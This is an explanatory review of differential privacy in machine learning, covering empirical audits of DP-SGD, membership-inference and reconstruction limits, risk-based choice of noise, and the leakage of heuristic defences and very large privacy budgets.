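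In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) audited image classifiers that had a privacy guarantee of ε = 10. For each test they trained 200 networks with a planted image and 200 without it. The attacker could choose the image but saw only the final model.

| Planted image | Audited ε, CIFAR-10 | Audited ε, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |
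| Image altered to mislead a classifier | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Image that varies in a direction where the data hardly vary | 2.93 | 3.46 |

All six results are far below 10, but 400 networks are too few to confirm a high ε directly. Even if an attack made no mistakes, testing it on 200 networks trained without the image could only establish, with 95% confidence, that its false-positive rate was below about 1.5%, which limits the audited ε to about 4.2. Modi and colleagues, like earlier auditors, therefore extrapolated along a Gaussian curve and reported the best of several tests, which can make the estimates too high.

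Other audits have come much closer to the guarantee. According to *Beyond Membership* (2025), Jayaraman and Evans found a large gap in the first audits of DP-SGD in 2019, and within two years another audit closed it by using a much more powerful attacker, who could choose the whole training set. Modi and colleagues cite later audits that came within 30% of the guarantee, including some in which the attacker saw only the final model. The guarantee is therefore nearly exact for the worst case it describes, and any slack comes from the difference between that case and an ordinary dataset.

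The amount of slack is uncertain because audited values depend on the auditor's skill. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) raised some estimates for CIFAR-10 classifiers threefold just by using a stronger attack. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that better-designed planted images also help at large budgets, but less reliably at ε = 1. Some published values are too high because auditors often calculate a bound at several thresholds and report the largest, which favours lucky results. When *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) corrected one well-known audit for this, the bound fell by 34% at ε = 1 and by 13% at ε = 8.

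Language models show a similar gap. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on company emails at ε = 4 and ε = 8. The audited ε was mostly above 1 when all the parameters were trained, but not always when only a small set of added parameters was trained.

Modi and colleagues also tried to lower the audited ε without changing the guarantee. During training, they repeatedly dropped the examples with the most extreme gradients in each class, up to a tenth of the data. In the six tests above, the audited ε fell to 0.7 or less, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They acknowledge that the lower ε may reflect a weakness in current audits rather than better privacy, since the filter removes the kind of example that auditors plant. The small drop in accuracy suggests that these private networks learned little from their most unusual examples.

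### Why copying a record is harder than detecting it

A privacy budget too weak to prevent an attacker from detecting a record can still prevent reconstruction, which requires choosing correctly among an enormous number of possibilities rather than answering one yes-or-no question. Suppose a customer's nine-digit account number appears in one training record, and an outsider has one chance in a billion of guessing it. Under the Gaussian guarantee at ε = 8, access to the model can raise this chance to at most about 1 in 130,000. The protection weakens quickly with repetition. If the number appears in three records, the limit rises to 16%.

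*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) shows how large the budget can be before reconstruction becomes possible. It expresses the budget as ρ, the zCDP measure that Google uses for its keyboard models. A ρ of about 1.05 guarantees ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Their proof uses the fact that a private model can reveal at most ρ nats of information about one record, even to an attacker who knows all the others. If the record consists of d independent numbers, this information has to cover all of them. For numbers from a normal distribution, the squared error of any reconstruction, as a share of the error from simply guessing the average, is at least

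e^(−2ρ/d).

| Unknown numbers in the record, d | Lowest possible error at ρ = 1.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 3,072 (as many as in a CIFAR-10 image) | 99.9% |

The attacker learns almost nothing about a record with thousands of independent unknowns, but could learn a single unknown number fairly accurately. Real photographs lie between these cases because neighbouring pixels are similar, so how much the attacker learns depends on their effective dimension.

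Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also found an attack that succeeds once ρ is well above d, so the limit is roughly the right size. They tested the attack on a linear model that distinguishes photographs of elephants from photographs of pandas, and at every image resolution they tried, reconstruction started to work when ρ was close to d. For CIFAR-10-sized images, that would mean an ε of more than 3,000, or a lower ε if the attacker exploits the similarity between pixels. The proof that the attack works covers only linear regression with noise added to the finished parameters, so the threshold for deep networks could be higher.

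Reconstruction can succeed at small budgets when records are simpler or the method is different. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) attacked private random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and partly reconstructed their training data at ε = 1 and ε = 5. The attack's error was significantly lower than that of random guessing, though some of that advantage may have come from general patterns in the data, which differential privacy does not hide.

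Feldman's bound on the accuracy lost on rare cases no longer implies any loss once ε reaches about 2.3 for ten classes, far below the budgets at which anyone could copy a photograph. A developer who wants to prevent only copying, not detection, could therefore in principle let a model memorise rare labels and recover much of the accuracy. This does not help if the label itself is sensitive, as with a diagnosis.

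### Choosing the noise from a stated risk

A developer who knows which harm to prevent can choose the amount of noise for that harm instead of using a conventional ε. Kulynych and colleagues consider three harms: re-identification, where an attacker finds a description that fits exactly one person in the data; attribute inference, where the attacker works out an unknown fact about someone; and reconstruction. They proved that their formula limits the risk of all three, given the attacker's chance of success without the model.

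The developer can estimate the starting chance or assume the worst case. For a Gaussian guarantee, the worst-case rise is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, which is about 11 percentage points at ε = 1, 20 at ε = 2 and 60 at ε = 8. A developer who will accept a rise of 15 points can therefore use an ε of about 1.5.

Older methods overstate these risks. For the state-level results of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard upper bound on the improvement in attribute inference is more than 99 percentage points. A more careful calculation, based on Rényi differential privacy, lowers the bound to 73 points, and Kulynych and colleagues' formula lowers it to 52.

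With the more precise formula, a developer can meet the same risk limit with about 20% less noise. This reduction produced the 18-point accuracy gain that Kulynych and colleagues report with GPT-2, so imprecise accounting alone had caused that loss. But the reduction is relative to the Rényi calculation, so a developer who already sets ε with an up-to-date accountant would not be able to use less noise. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that a developer could make a release look safer than it is by assuming too low a starting chance.

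### Very large budgets and unproven defences

Accuracy loss shrinks further if developers accept privacy budgets (ε) in the hundreds or thousands, but the formal limit on membership inference then disappears. Researchers disagree about whether training with such large budgets has any value. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested attacks on private models at several budgets and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

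*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) makes a strong case for the other side. It compares DP-SGD with heuristic defences, which change the training or the model's output in ways that seem to protect privacy but are not proven to. The designers of these defences usually claim higher accuracy than DP-SGD and good resistance to attacks.

Aerni and colleagues showed that the usual privacy tests miss the worst leaks because they average over the whole dataset. They trained 20,000 ordinary networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and attacked each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 4% of training images on average, but it detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images had wrong labels or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land. Adding more safe examples to a dataset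 improves the average without protecting the people whose data is most exposed.

They then tested five heuristic defences on planted images that imitated the most exposed ones, and adapted the attack to each defence. Measured leakage rose by a factor of 2 to more than 50. The attack detected 72% of the planted images against one defence that had seemed among the safest. That defence trains the final model only on synthetic images, which look nothing like the private ones.

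For comparison, they tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, ignoring its privacy guarantee. It reached 88% accuracy with ε above 3,000 and 91% with ε above 10⁸, whereas De and colleagues reached 81% at ε = 8. Even the best heuristic defence leaked ten times as much as the 88% network and was slightly less accurate. The defences about as accurate as the 91% network leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it no longer protected the most exposed images well. They suggest that the last few points of accuracy may require memorising rare examples, as Feldman's theory predicts. That is plausible, but a better training method might still reach 92% without exposing these images.

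Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that a large ε is a poor reason to choose a method with no guarantee. The same ε can also produce very different error rates, depending on the number of possible answers. If people choose a favourite emoji from 3,790 and randomise their answers for privacy, 99.92% of the reports are wrong at ε = ln 3, about 1.1. For 75% of them to be true, ε has to be 9.3, whereas ln 3 is enough for a yes-or-no question. Cyffers accepts that developers may use large budgets when nothing better works, but objects to advertising the result as fully private. Apple once advertised a budget of 1 while its system allowed 16 per day, so the total became meaningless within days.

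The main objection to relying on budgets this large is that the only evidence for their safety is that attacks have failed so far. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, show how quickly that evidence can change. They fine-tuned a billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on company emails with a noise multiplier of 0.004, far too low for a meaningful guarantee. The model eventually predicted new emails as well as one trained without privacy, although it needed about twice as many steps as a model trained with clipping alone.

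Even this tiny amount of noise greatly reduced leakage, and tests with every existing type of planted text indicated that the model was reasonably safe. Mitchell and colleagues then planted unusual but realistic emails written by a language model. Leakage rose above the level they consider concerning, and they concluded that the noise was too weak to be safe. A developer who had published the model on the strength of the older tests could not have withdrawn it.
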